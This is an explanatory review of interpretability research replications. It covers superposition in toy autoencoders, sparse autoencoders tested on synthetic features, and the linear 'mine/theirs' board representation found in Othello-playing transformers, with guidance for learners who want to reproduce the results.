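When both features were important and often active, the resulting map of the loss had a minimum near $W = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2})$, where the two weights are equal. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime, because the network stores the sum of the two features and their separate values can't be recovered from it. The authors had seen networks merge features this way only when the features were correlated, and replied that they hadn't realised it could happen otherwise. McGrath's analysis leaves out the biases, so a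 learner who trains the full model should not expect the same boundary.

McGrath's map also explained the blurred corner of the phase diagram. In that region, the best weights move smoothly from storing one feature to storing both in opposite directions, so there is no sharp boundary. The switch between opposite and equal weights, however, appears to be abrupt. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the map had two minima, and he suggested that jumps between such minima might explain the sudden changes during training. He did not test this on larger networks.

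### Does the activation function matter?

Sachan commented more broadly that the phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function", which suggested that some functions encourage superposition more than others. If so, the published diagram partly reflects the choice of ReLU.

The full analysis appeared a month later in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, where Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) changed both the task and the activation function. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs with too few neurons, rather than store and recover the inputs as the original does. Squaring is easier to analyse than the ReLU, so they could calculate how much of a dimension each feature should get.

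Their explanation treats dimensions as a limited resource. A network lowers its loss most by giving extra room to whichever feature benefits most. Features end up sharing dimensions if each further bit of room helps a feature less than the last, but if each bit helps more, the loss is lowest when some features get a whole dimension and others get nothing.

In the squaring model, kurtosis alone determines which of these cases occurs. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1, and it is higher for features that are usually zero. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and uniform between $-a$ and $a$ when active, has kurtosis $1.8/p$, so sharing requires $p$ below 0.6.

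Scherlis and colleagues then trained both models with three activation functions, squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoother relative of ReLU). The Redwood model's diagram kept the same general shape with all three. The original model had a large region where features got almost exactly half a dimension each, which indicates that they were arranged in opposite pairs, while in the Redwood model a feature's share changed smoothly. With six features in three dimensions, the original model kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The Redwood model never did this.

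The paper therefore supports a weaker claim than the comment did. Scherlis and colleagues write only that some aspects of the diagram seem to depend on "the nonlinearity and/or model", and they describe the differences between the two tasks in the most detail. In both models, very important features get their own dimension, very unimportant ones get none, and superposition appears in between if the features are sparse enough.

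### Same loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built on their replication to ask whether superposition can be avoided. They randomly mixed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the original features. About eight features were active at a time.

Networks that differed only in learning rate reached the same loss with very different representations. In some, most neurons responded to many features. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron that responded only to that feature. The loss curve therefore did not indicate how interpretable a network was.

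These single-feature neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried subtracting 1 from all the biases before training. At first no neuron activated and the network could not learn, but a small amount of weight decay on the biases gradually reactivated the neurons. Networks that started this way developed mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate. The method worked less reliably when the task was to compute absolute values. It also needs more neurons than features, which would take a lot of compute in a large model.

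### How independent were the replications?

The agreement of six reports is good evidence that the core plots are correct, but the reports were not fully independent. Schiefer was an author of the original paper, and Jermyn was also an author of Redwood's. The replicators had all talked to the original team, and a researcher who tried and failed would have been less likely to appear in the comments. Most of the reports repeated the basic results, but none lists the experiments on correlated features, adversarial attacks, or computing absolute values in superposition. The other comments include early work on sparse autoencoders by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, and Nanda's study of a transformer that plays Othello, but neither repeats the paper's experiments.

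The follow-up paper, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), shows that this format could also reveal disagreements. Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same autoencoder on a fixed number of examples instead of an endless supply. When there were few examples, the network stored each one as a direction instead of storing the underlying features. It stored features when there were many examples. At intermediate dataset sizes, adding data increased the test loss.

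Jermyn replicated this and found the same three regimes, but at different numbers of examples. His networks began to learn features at 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the paper, and his test loss in the middle regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the paper. He repeated his runs and got the same differences. Neither he nor the authors could find the cause. The authors suspected that some training setting differed, and said they cared more that the transition exists than where it occurs.

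He then investigated what determines where the transition falls. It moved when he changed how rare the features were, but not when he changed the weight decay. Networks with two hidden dimensions began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. The pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions.

### Later learners and later theory

In 2024 a learner who publishes as Keltin filled the gaps in coverage with a notebook that replicates every plot in the paper. According to *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion*, Keltin began in autumn 2023 by recreating a few plots while reading the paper. Keltin rewrote the training code a couple of times as the project grew. The announcement reports no disagreement with the paper.

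By then researchers had begun to use the model to test other methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and tests it on this autoencoder because the correct answer is known to be one mechanism for each column of $W$. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) rebuilds the autoencoder in an appendix and finds 16 or 17 features in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20 dimensions. Those counts come from a single random seed, so they are a weaker check than the repeated runs in the original.

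In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) confirmed part of the argument for a closely related model. They removed the bias and replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube. They proved that a network with $d$ dimensions and no superposition can reduce the loss by an amount at most proportional to $pd$. With cubes and sufficiently rare features, superposition raises this to $pd^3$. A purely linear network gains nothing from superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had said.

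The original experiments used at most a few hundred features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks stored some features and ignored the rest, even though all were equally important and equally common. Wider networks stored more features, and sufficiently wide ones stored them all.

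The reason resembles the two-feature calculation. Ignoring a feature adds loss proportional to $p$, while storing it adds loss roughly proportional to $p^2$, which shrinks as the network gets wider. The width at which storing every feature becomes worthwhile is proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, where $k$ is the average number of active features.

In 2025 a mentee in SPAR, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, changed the loss to count only the error on one chosen feature per input. The network, which had no ReLU, gave each of 100 features a direction in two dimensions. When tested on one feature at a time, it gave the highest output to the correct feature for 31 of the 100.

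The finding that superposition needs a non-linearity still holds for networks that have to reconstruct their whole input. The new result appears to contradict it because the loss is different. The original loss penalises a network for outputting features that are absent, and the new one doesn't, so interference increases the loss much less. Other researchers objected that this makes the task unrealistically easy, and the mentee agreed that much of the result was due to the loss. A learner can test the original claim by removing the ReLU and leaving the original loss unchanged.

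## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data: a replication that preceded a widely used method

In the superposition experiments, each feature's direction is a column of $W$. Researchers can record a language model's activations, but they don't know which features are mixed together in them, or even how many features there are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. It passed an early test on synthetic data in 2022. Two researchers replicated that test in 2023, published their code, and later co-wrote one of the two papers that established the method for language models.

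### Recovering directions that overlap

Suppose that each activation vector $x$ has $n$ numbers and is a weighted sum of $m$ feature directions, with $m$ larger than $n$:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Knowing all the directions $f_j$ is not usually enough to work out the strengths $a_j$, because there are more unknowns than equations. Knowing that most of the strengths are zero helps. With three directions in a plane, many different mixtures could produce the same point if all three can be active together. If only one is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three rays from the origin, and a plot of enough activations shows where the rays are. Sparse coding, which dates from the 1990s, extends this idea to many dimensions and several active features.

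A sparse autoencoder is one of the simplest ways to do it. The superposition model squeezed its input into fewer numbers, whereas this network expands its input into more:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dc$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j |c_j|$$

The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, together called the dictionary. The entries of $c$, called latents, give the strength of each direction in the current input. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The columns of $D$ must have length one; otherwise, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

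The penalty also makes the active latents too small. If a single feature has strength 2 and $\alpha$ is 1, the loss is $(2-c)^2 + c$, where $c$ is the latent's activation, and it is lowest at $c = 1.5$. In general the latent is too small by $\alpha/2$, so a learner should check the directions separately from the strengths.

With synthetic data, the learner can compare the dictionary with the true directions. The usual score is the mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, it finds the learned direction at the smallest angle and takes the cosine of that angle, then averages over the features:

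$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1, whatever order its columns are in. A dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions still scores about 0.19, because each feature is scored against whichever direction happens to be closest. Surplus directions that match no feature don't lower the score. An average of 0.7 could mean that every feature is roughly right, or that some are exact and others are missing. Plotting the similarity for each feature shows which.

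### The test of 2022

In late 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published an interim report on sparse autoencoders. They placed 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. About five features were active in each input, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

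The autoencoder recovered nearly all of the directions for values of $\alpha$ from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries one to eight times as large as the true number of features. This mildly surprised the researchers, who had thought the network might reconstruct its inputs well using the wrong directions. That did happen when $\alpha$ was too low, so a low reconstruction error could not confirm that the network had found the features.

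They then tried the method on a small six-layer language model. They had no true features to compare with, so they relied on signs that had accompanied success on the synthetic data. One was that dead latents, which never activate, appeared once the dictionary was larger than necessary. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which they reasoned was unlikely to occur among the many possible wrong solutions. On the language model, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents in the layer they highlighted, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether they had found the model's features. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

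The synthetic results also showed a suspiciously regular pattern in which larger dictionaries needed a larger $\alpha$. A reader, Charlie Steiner, asked whether the code was dividing the loss by the number of dimensions. The code was averaging the L1 penalty over the latents, which the report's formula had omitted. With averaging, doubling the dictionary halves the penalty on each active latent, so $\alpha$ has to double to compensate. Sharkey corrected the text and at first defended the averaging, but he later called it "pretty silly" because it had made good settings harder to find. He recalled that Logan Riggs Smith identified the problem while working on the 2023 paper. A reimplementation that followed the original formula would have summed the penalty instead, and the difference between its pattern and the reported one might have exposed the omission.

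### From the replication to the papers

The slides for *Minor sparse coding update*, which Sharkey posted on 30 April 2023, describe a harder synthetic test with eight times as many features as dimensions. The team also switched to a much smaller language model, with only 16 numbers in its residual stream, and its plots looked more like the synthetic ones than the previous model's had. A random sample of the learned features included the 9 in dates such as 19xx and the full stop after "Mr" or "Dr". Several others had no single meaning, such as one that responded both to posts with zero upvotes and to the word "my".

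Conjecture's code was proprietary. In mid-2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith reimplemented the synthetic experiments and released their code for others to test and extend. They put three of their plots beside the originals, showing recovery of the true features, dead latents, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Sharkey answered their questions, so the replication was not fully independent. Cunningham and Riggs Smith also reported that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and, more recently, Adam Shai had replicated the work.

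About two weeks later, *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers* extended the replication to a small language model with a 32-dimensional residual stream. Cunningham and Riggs reported reproducing all the core results.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied the method to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. GPT-4 wrote a description of each learned feature from examples of text that activated it, and another language model used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activation. The sparse features scored higher on average than single neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and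 was minimal in the last one. Individual scores also varied widely, with the first five features in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

On 4 October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar work in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. They found no single metric that showed whether an autoencoder was working, so they relied on detailed studies of individual features as well as broader measurements.

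The replication was an early stage of the work that led to the Cunningham paper. Its announcement listed the next steps as small transformers, larger models, and an automated comparison with neurons, and the same researchers went on to do all three. Sharkey supervised the project and is an author of the paper, which describes its method as "Building on Sharkey et al." The replication may not have been necessary, though, since a team supervised by Sharkey could have learned the method from him.

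The link to Anthropic's paper is weaker. Bricken had commented on a draft of the 2022 report, and when it appeared, an Anthropic researcher replied that the company was already working on very similar things. Bricken and colleagues say their autoencoder is similar to Sharkey's and describe the other reports as independent investigations. They give two reasons for choosing the autoencoder, neither involving the replication. It could handle very large datasets, and it was about as powerful as a layer of the language model, so it was less likely to extract features that the model could not use.

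Sharkey estimated that the 2022 report brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. His estimate is for the original report, and nobody has published one for the replication.

### Do the autoencoders find separate features?

Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (22 February 2024) that the L1 penalty could lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong features. Suppose two features at right angles are both active with strength 1. Representing them separately takes two latents of strength 1, for a penalty of $2\alpha$. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\alpha$. If the features often occur together, the autoencoder may learn their combination instead of the individual features.

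Three weeks later Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on about the smallest possible example. They used two pairs of features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. They trained the autoencoder from the superposition experiments to compress these inputs into two dimensions. It stored the two colours in opposite directions on one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions on the other. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations.

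Most of the learned directions pointed diagonally between the axes, so each stood for a combination such as "green circle". Changing the learning rate, changing the penalty, or adding an extra penalty on directions that were too similar did not reliably fix this. The combinations were even cleaner when each colour's strength was independent of the shape's, which surprised the researchers. When 75 percent of inputs contained only one feature, the autoencoders found the separate features more often, but still not reliably.

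The replies changed what the experiment seemed to show. One commenter pointed out that the sparse autoencoder received only points in a plane, not the original features, and that other sets of directions could describe those points equally well. Another observed that when the colour and shape always had equal strength, every point lay on a diagonal. The diagonals were arguably the true features of that data. Anders agreed that the first dataset had been badly designed, and later doubted that two sets of features were the best way to study the problem.

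The second commenter also explained the result by the data's principal components, the directions in which it varies most. But this data varies equally in every direction, so principal components cannot favour the diagonals. The L1 penalty can. Both sets of directions reconstruct the points perfectly, which leaves the penalty to decide between them. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average sum of the latents is:

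| Input | Separate features | Diagonal combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Colour and shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One feature only | 0.50 | 0.71 |

For the middle row, the latents for a point with strengths $a$ and $b$ sum to $a+b$ on the axes and $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$ on the diagonals. The larger of two uniform numbers averages $2/3$, so when the strengths are independent, the diagonals still have a slightly smaller average sum, about 0.94 compared with 1 on the axes.

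The objective should favour separate features over combinations when 75 percent of the inputs contain one feature. With independent strengths, the averages are then 0.63 for separate features and 0.77 for combinations. An autoencoder that still learned combinations had therefore optimised its objective poorly. Till suspected something similar, replying that the networks often failed to reach the best loss, perhaps because two dimensions gave training so little room. The experiment thus mixed two problems, an objective that can favour combinations and a failure to optimise it.

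Riggs replied that the 2022 experiment, which used many more features and dimensions, had recovered the original features at some settings. Anders answered that the experiment's scores were averages, which could hide failures on a few strongly correlated features. Riggs agreed that someone would have to add a strongly correlated pair to the data and inspect it directly. A learner could do this with the replication's open code by making two features occur together 90 percent of the time and plotting each one's similarity score separately.

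### The method's standing in 2025 and 2026

*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) later found related failures at a larger scale, in autoencoders applied to a language model. The test was to identify a word's first letter, a task with known answers. Some latents that seemed to represent a letter failed to activate on some words beginning with it. Changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues traced it to the pressure for sparsity when features occur together.

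*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines a newer kind of autoencoder that sets the average number of active latents directly instead of using an L1 penalty. The autoencoder mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction if this number is too low, and mixes features in other ways if it is too high. The paper gives a method for finding the right number that works on toy models, and concludes that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that fully recovering the true features generally requires them to be extremely sparse.

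*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the 2022 result. They put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four modern designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones.

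The new data were far more crowded, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. The number of dimensions needed to separate $k$ active features out of $m$ grows roughly in proportion to $k\ln(m/k)$. That quantity is about 23 for Conjecture's data, which had 256 dimensions, and about 101 for the new data, which had 100. TopK still recovered the directions when features were equally common, so the data alone can't explain why the other three designs failed in that setting.

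Korznikov and colleagues also compared autoencoders fully trained on real language models with versions that had some weights frozen at, or kept close to, random values. These versions scored nearly as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). One version was only partly random, since its directions could turn until their cosine similarity with their starting positions fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) had already reported that measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar whether or not the transformer had been trained. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

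Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and they are still trying to improve it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that the usual toy tests are too small and too varied to compare designs. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some form hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. None of the five designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. The one that found the best features reconstructed the activations poorly, while another improved its reconstruction by fitting the interference between features. Training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics card, so a learner could repeat parts of the comparison.

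*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check the benchmarks. It compares 35 trained autoencoders, versions with random or shuffled weights, and an artificial autoencoder that returns the true features exactly. A reliable benchmark should rank the artificial autoencoder above the trained ones, and the versions with random or shuffled weights below them.

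## Othello-playing transformers: a re-analysis that changed the main finding

Models trained on board games are closer to real language models than models trained on synthetic features are. A short program can compute the board position from a list of moves, so the correct state of every square is known, but the network isn't explicitly trained to track the board or to store it in a particular way.

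In 2022 a team studied a transformer that had learned to make legal moves in Othello and concluded that it stored the board in a non-linear form. This result counted against the hope of finding features as directions in a network's activations. A few months later Nanda relabeled the probe's training data and found directions in the same network that represented the board.

### Learning the rules from lists of moves

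Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away in more than one direction, and the same disc may change colour many times in a game.

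In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream to predict the next move from the previous moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate token. The network was given no information about the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares were next to each other. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves were allowed and nothing about strategy.

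The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on the full test set was still only 0.02 percent. A network trained on about 140,000 games between strong human players had an error rate of 5.17 percent.

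### Reading the board and editing it

The researchers then trained probes (small classifiers that take the network's activations as input) to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried a linear probe and a non-linear one with a single hidden layer. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
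| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 20 percent on this three-way choice is close to what a probe could achieve without any information about disc colour. The board gains one disc per move, so on average about 53 percent of its squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on about 27 percent of squares.

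The non-linear probe's success could have meant that the probe was working out the board for itself from simpler information. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the network used what the probe read. They picked a square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the activation vector $x$ until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

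Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its disagreement with $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. This is gradient descent, as in training, but on the activations instead of the weights. The researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because otherwise later layers restored information about the original board.

Li and colleagues compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ moves that were legal on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The edits reduced the average count from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, the count fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's predictions therefore depended on something closely tied to the board. They concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way".

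### Mine and theirs

Nanda believed the board representation was real because the edits had succeeded, but he suspected that the methods were more powerful than necessary. Transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily pick out features stored as directions. He expected a simpler method to find the board representation if later layers were using it.

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), reported that the network does represent the board linearly. Directions in its activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This suits the task because the network predicts moves for both sides, and both follow the same rules. Storing discs as "mine" and "theirs" lets it use the same weights for either player, while storing them as black and white would require two versions of every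 rule.

It also explains why a linear probe for colour fails. Let $s$ be the value that the network stores for an occupied square, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs":

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Stored value $s$ | Answer the colour probe must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 (mine) | Black |
| Black | White | −1 (theirs) | White |
| White | Black | −1 (theirs) | Black |
| White | White | +1 (mine) | White |

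Each stored value appears once with each colour, so $s$ alone gives no information about colour. Adding whose turn it is as a second input doesn't help a linear probe either. Let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The probe computes a score $\alpha s + \beta t + \gamma$, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores in the two black rows add up to $2\gamma$, and so do the scores in the two white rows, so $\gamma$ would have to be both positive and negative.

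A probe with a hidden layer avoids this difficulty because it can compute $\text{ReLU}(s+t) + \text{ReLU}(-s-t)$, which equals 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Nanda suggested that the original non-linear probe had learned a similar combination of turn and ownership, though he didn't inspect the probe to check.

Nanda later learned of a discussion between Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. As he understood it, Olah had predicted that the representation was linear and that the probe was doing its own computation on top of it, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly non-linear. Olah's prediction is more convincing than an explanation made up afterwards, although Nanda's account of it is second-hand.

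### How the weekend went

Nanda did the main work in about 20 hours over two and a half days, and the write-up took much longer. Li's team had released the network, the data and the code, so he only had to train the probes. He spent the first half-hour to an hour playing Othello against a computer because he had never learned the game. He also spent about four hours making attractive plots, and later thought he could have spent much less.

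He first measured how much each layer raised or lowered the logits of legal moves. He then looked through the attention patterns but learned little from them. Some heads attended only to every other move, which was the first clue to the answer, but he didn't recognise it as one.

Next he tried activation patching. A suitable pair of inputs is hard to find in Othello, because changing an early move changes the rest of the game. He couldn't find a principled solution, so he took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, which made a particular square illegal. Patching whole layers showed which ones mattered, and patching a single neuron, L5N1393, alone recovered 75 percent of the effect on that square's logit.

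He had already run the network on 50 games, so he looked at the 30 moves, out of 3,000, that activated this neuron most. Two neighbouring squares on a diagonal always held discs of opposite colours, but which one was black varied. When he relabelled the discs by owner, one square always held the opponent's disc and the other held a disc of the player to move. He then wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

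He was inclined to examine more neurons first, but he decided to train a linear probe immediately because the idea would matter a lot if it was right. He had never trained a probe before. Relabelling the board after every move looked fiddly, so he trained one probe on the moves where black plays and another on the moves where white plays. Within each set, "mine" always refers to the same colour, so ordinary colour labels work. He guessed the layer and the training settings, and the first long run succeeded.

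The two probes' directions were nearly opposite, and each probe worked fairly well on the other player's moves once he swapped the labels. This is stronger evidence than either probe's accuracy that the two representations are related, because there would be no reason to expect unrelated representations to point in opposite directions.

Some of his intermediate findings were misleading. One plot seemed to show several neurons in the middle of the network computing whether particular squares were empty, and he drafted a passage about it. He then realised that this made little sense, because a square is empty unless someone has played there, which a single attention layer can check. Only empty squares are legal moves, so his direction for "empty" overlapped heavily with the direction that raises the logit for playing on that square, and the neurons were probably helping to choose moves.

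L5N1393 was also a less reliable detector of the expected diagonal pattern than it first appeared. Nearly all its high activations occurred when the pattern was present, but the pattern was sometimes present when the neuron's activation was negative.

Nanda credits much of his speed to being willing to make rough decisions, but he warns that he was probably lucky and doesn't know whether beginners should work this way. He already knew which techniques to try and how to read their results. A newcomer can more safely copy his choice of a narrow question. He was trying to explain one neuron's effect on one square in one game, and the answer applied to the whole board.

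### Testing the linear account properly

Nanda tested his own edits in a handful of case studies, which he considered the weakest part of the project. He reversed the sign of a square's coordinate after one of the middle layers, and in the first game he tried, the network's predictions changed as expected. In other games he had to make a larger change or edit an earlier layer, and the network usually gave newly legal moves a lower probability than moves that had been legal all along.

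Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, supplied the systematic test. Andrew Lee ran all the paper's experiments, and Wattenberg joined the work that had disproved his own expectation. They compared three probes on the original network:

| Probe | Highest accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
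| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 99.6% |

With the right labels, the simpler probe was the most accurate of the three. To edit the model's representation of the board, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction for the desired state to the residual stream at each edited layer. On 1,000 test cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Editing only one or two layers worked less well. The researchers suggest that information from unedited layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers partly undo the edit.

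The original measurements were correct. Linear colour probes do fail on this network, and anyone who reran the code or reimplemented the paper would have found the same thing. The mistake was to infer from this failure that the network had no linear representation of the board, when the experiment had tested only one way of describing the board. The re-analysis strengthened the paper's larger claim, that the network represents the board and uses it, because a simpler edit to the network's activations worked just as well.

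Wattenberg offered an analogy for the disagreement. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on the choice of feature, and the most natural feature for a person may not be the most useful one for the task.

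The linear directions also let researchers trace parts of the calculation. For example, the first attention stage copies forward information about past moves, which is enough to identify empty squares. A probe for empty squares was 76.8 percent accurate just before this stage and 98.9 percent just after it.

Nanda and colleagues also found directions for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs made the network treat it as unflipped in many cases. The network averaged 0.49 errors with this edit and 1.69 without it.

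### Rebuilding the result

A learner can start with the released network, and the ARENA course has an Othello tutorial. The main experiment is short. The learner trains one linear probe on colour labels and another on mine/theirs labels, then compares their accuracy. The first should reach around 75 percent, and the second should exceed 98 percent from the middle layers onwards. The probes don't need much data. Nanda used four million games but thought far fewer would be enough, and a later student project managed with 10,000.

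The most likely bug is in the labels. If black is +1 and white is −1, reversing the signs at every second position converts colours to owners only while the players alternate. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the other player then moves again, so the signs are reversed at the wrong positions for the rest of the game. Nanda dropped games with passes. A program that keeps them needs to track whose turn it is. A learner should also decide how to treat the first and last few moves. Nanda excluded them because the network behaved differently there, which made his task somewhat easier than the original one.

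The editing experiment works best with a disc whose flip makes at least one move legal and another illegal. Many flips leave the legal moves unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would appear to succeed. The number of errors without any edit is the necessary baseline.

### Where the edits stop working

A probe can be highly accurate in a layer where edits don't change the output. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and confirmed that probes predict ownership more accurately than colour, at about 99.5 percent versus 76 percent. Their edits changed the predicted moves mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, where the probes were most accurate, the edits had no visible effect, probably because the network had already used the board to choose its moves.

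Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from one-layer networks, but editing that board representation didn't change the predictions in the expected way. The researchers conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it. The architecture makes this likely, because a one-layer network has no later layer to use a board that appears in its only layer's output. A network with four layers and one head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one.

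*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024), a student project in a research fellowship at the University of Chicago, began as a replication and went on to test the limits of the edits. Baldwin retrained the network on five million games, rebuilt the probes, and showed that an edit in one layer could flip two discs at once or put a disc on an empty square.

Other edits affected squares they weren't meant to change. In one position, changing the disc in the corner square A1 should not have affected the legal moves, but it also changed the network's record of B2, the next square on the diagonal, and the network then gave a legal move a low probability. The directions representing the two squares were not at right angles. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network itself mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a weak correlation between their states.

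Baldwin inverted the probe to avoid adjusting squares one by one. He took a complete board from another game, calculated an activation vector that the probe would decode as that board, and overwrote the entire residual stream at the current position with it. This destroys anything else stored there, so he expected incoherent output, but the network assigned most of its probability to moves that were legal on the substituted board. In about 28,000 tests, the fourth and fifth layers gave the cleanest results, although the probe was most accurate in the sixth.

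The project also filled a gap in the explanation of the original result. Nanda's guess about the non-linear probe requires the network to represent whose turn it is, and Baldwin found that a linear probe could read this with over 99 percent accuracy. Reversing this representation in an early layer made the network rebuild most of the board from the other player's side, with some mistakes.

His last experiment was less successful. He generated games in which each random player favoured one corner of the board, and trained a new network on them. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99 percent accuracy, but edits never fully reversed the preference, and they also disturbed the board representation. A probe on the original network, which was trained without biased players, was 93 percent accurate, because a player who favours a corner leaves discs there. Most of the probe's accuracy could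 therefore have come from information about the board.

### Is it a model of the game?

The Othello results became a standard example in the debate over whether next-token predictors build "world models", meaning internal models of whatever produced their training data. Nanda cautions that the results show such a model is possible, but that Othello is an unusually favourable case because the network has only one task and the board contains everything it needs. He also notes that giving every square its own directions takes up about 128 of the 512 dimensions, which a language model with many other things to store might not have room for.

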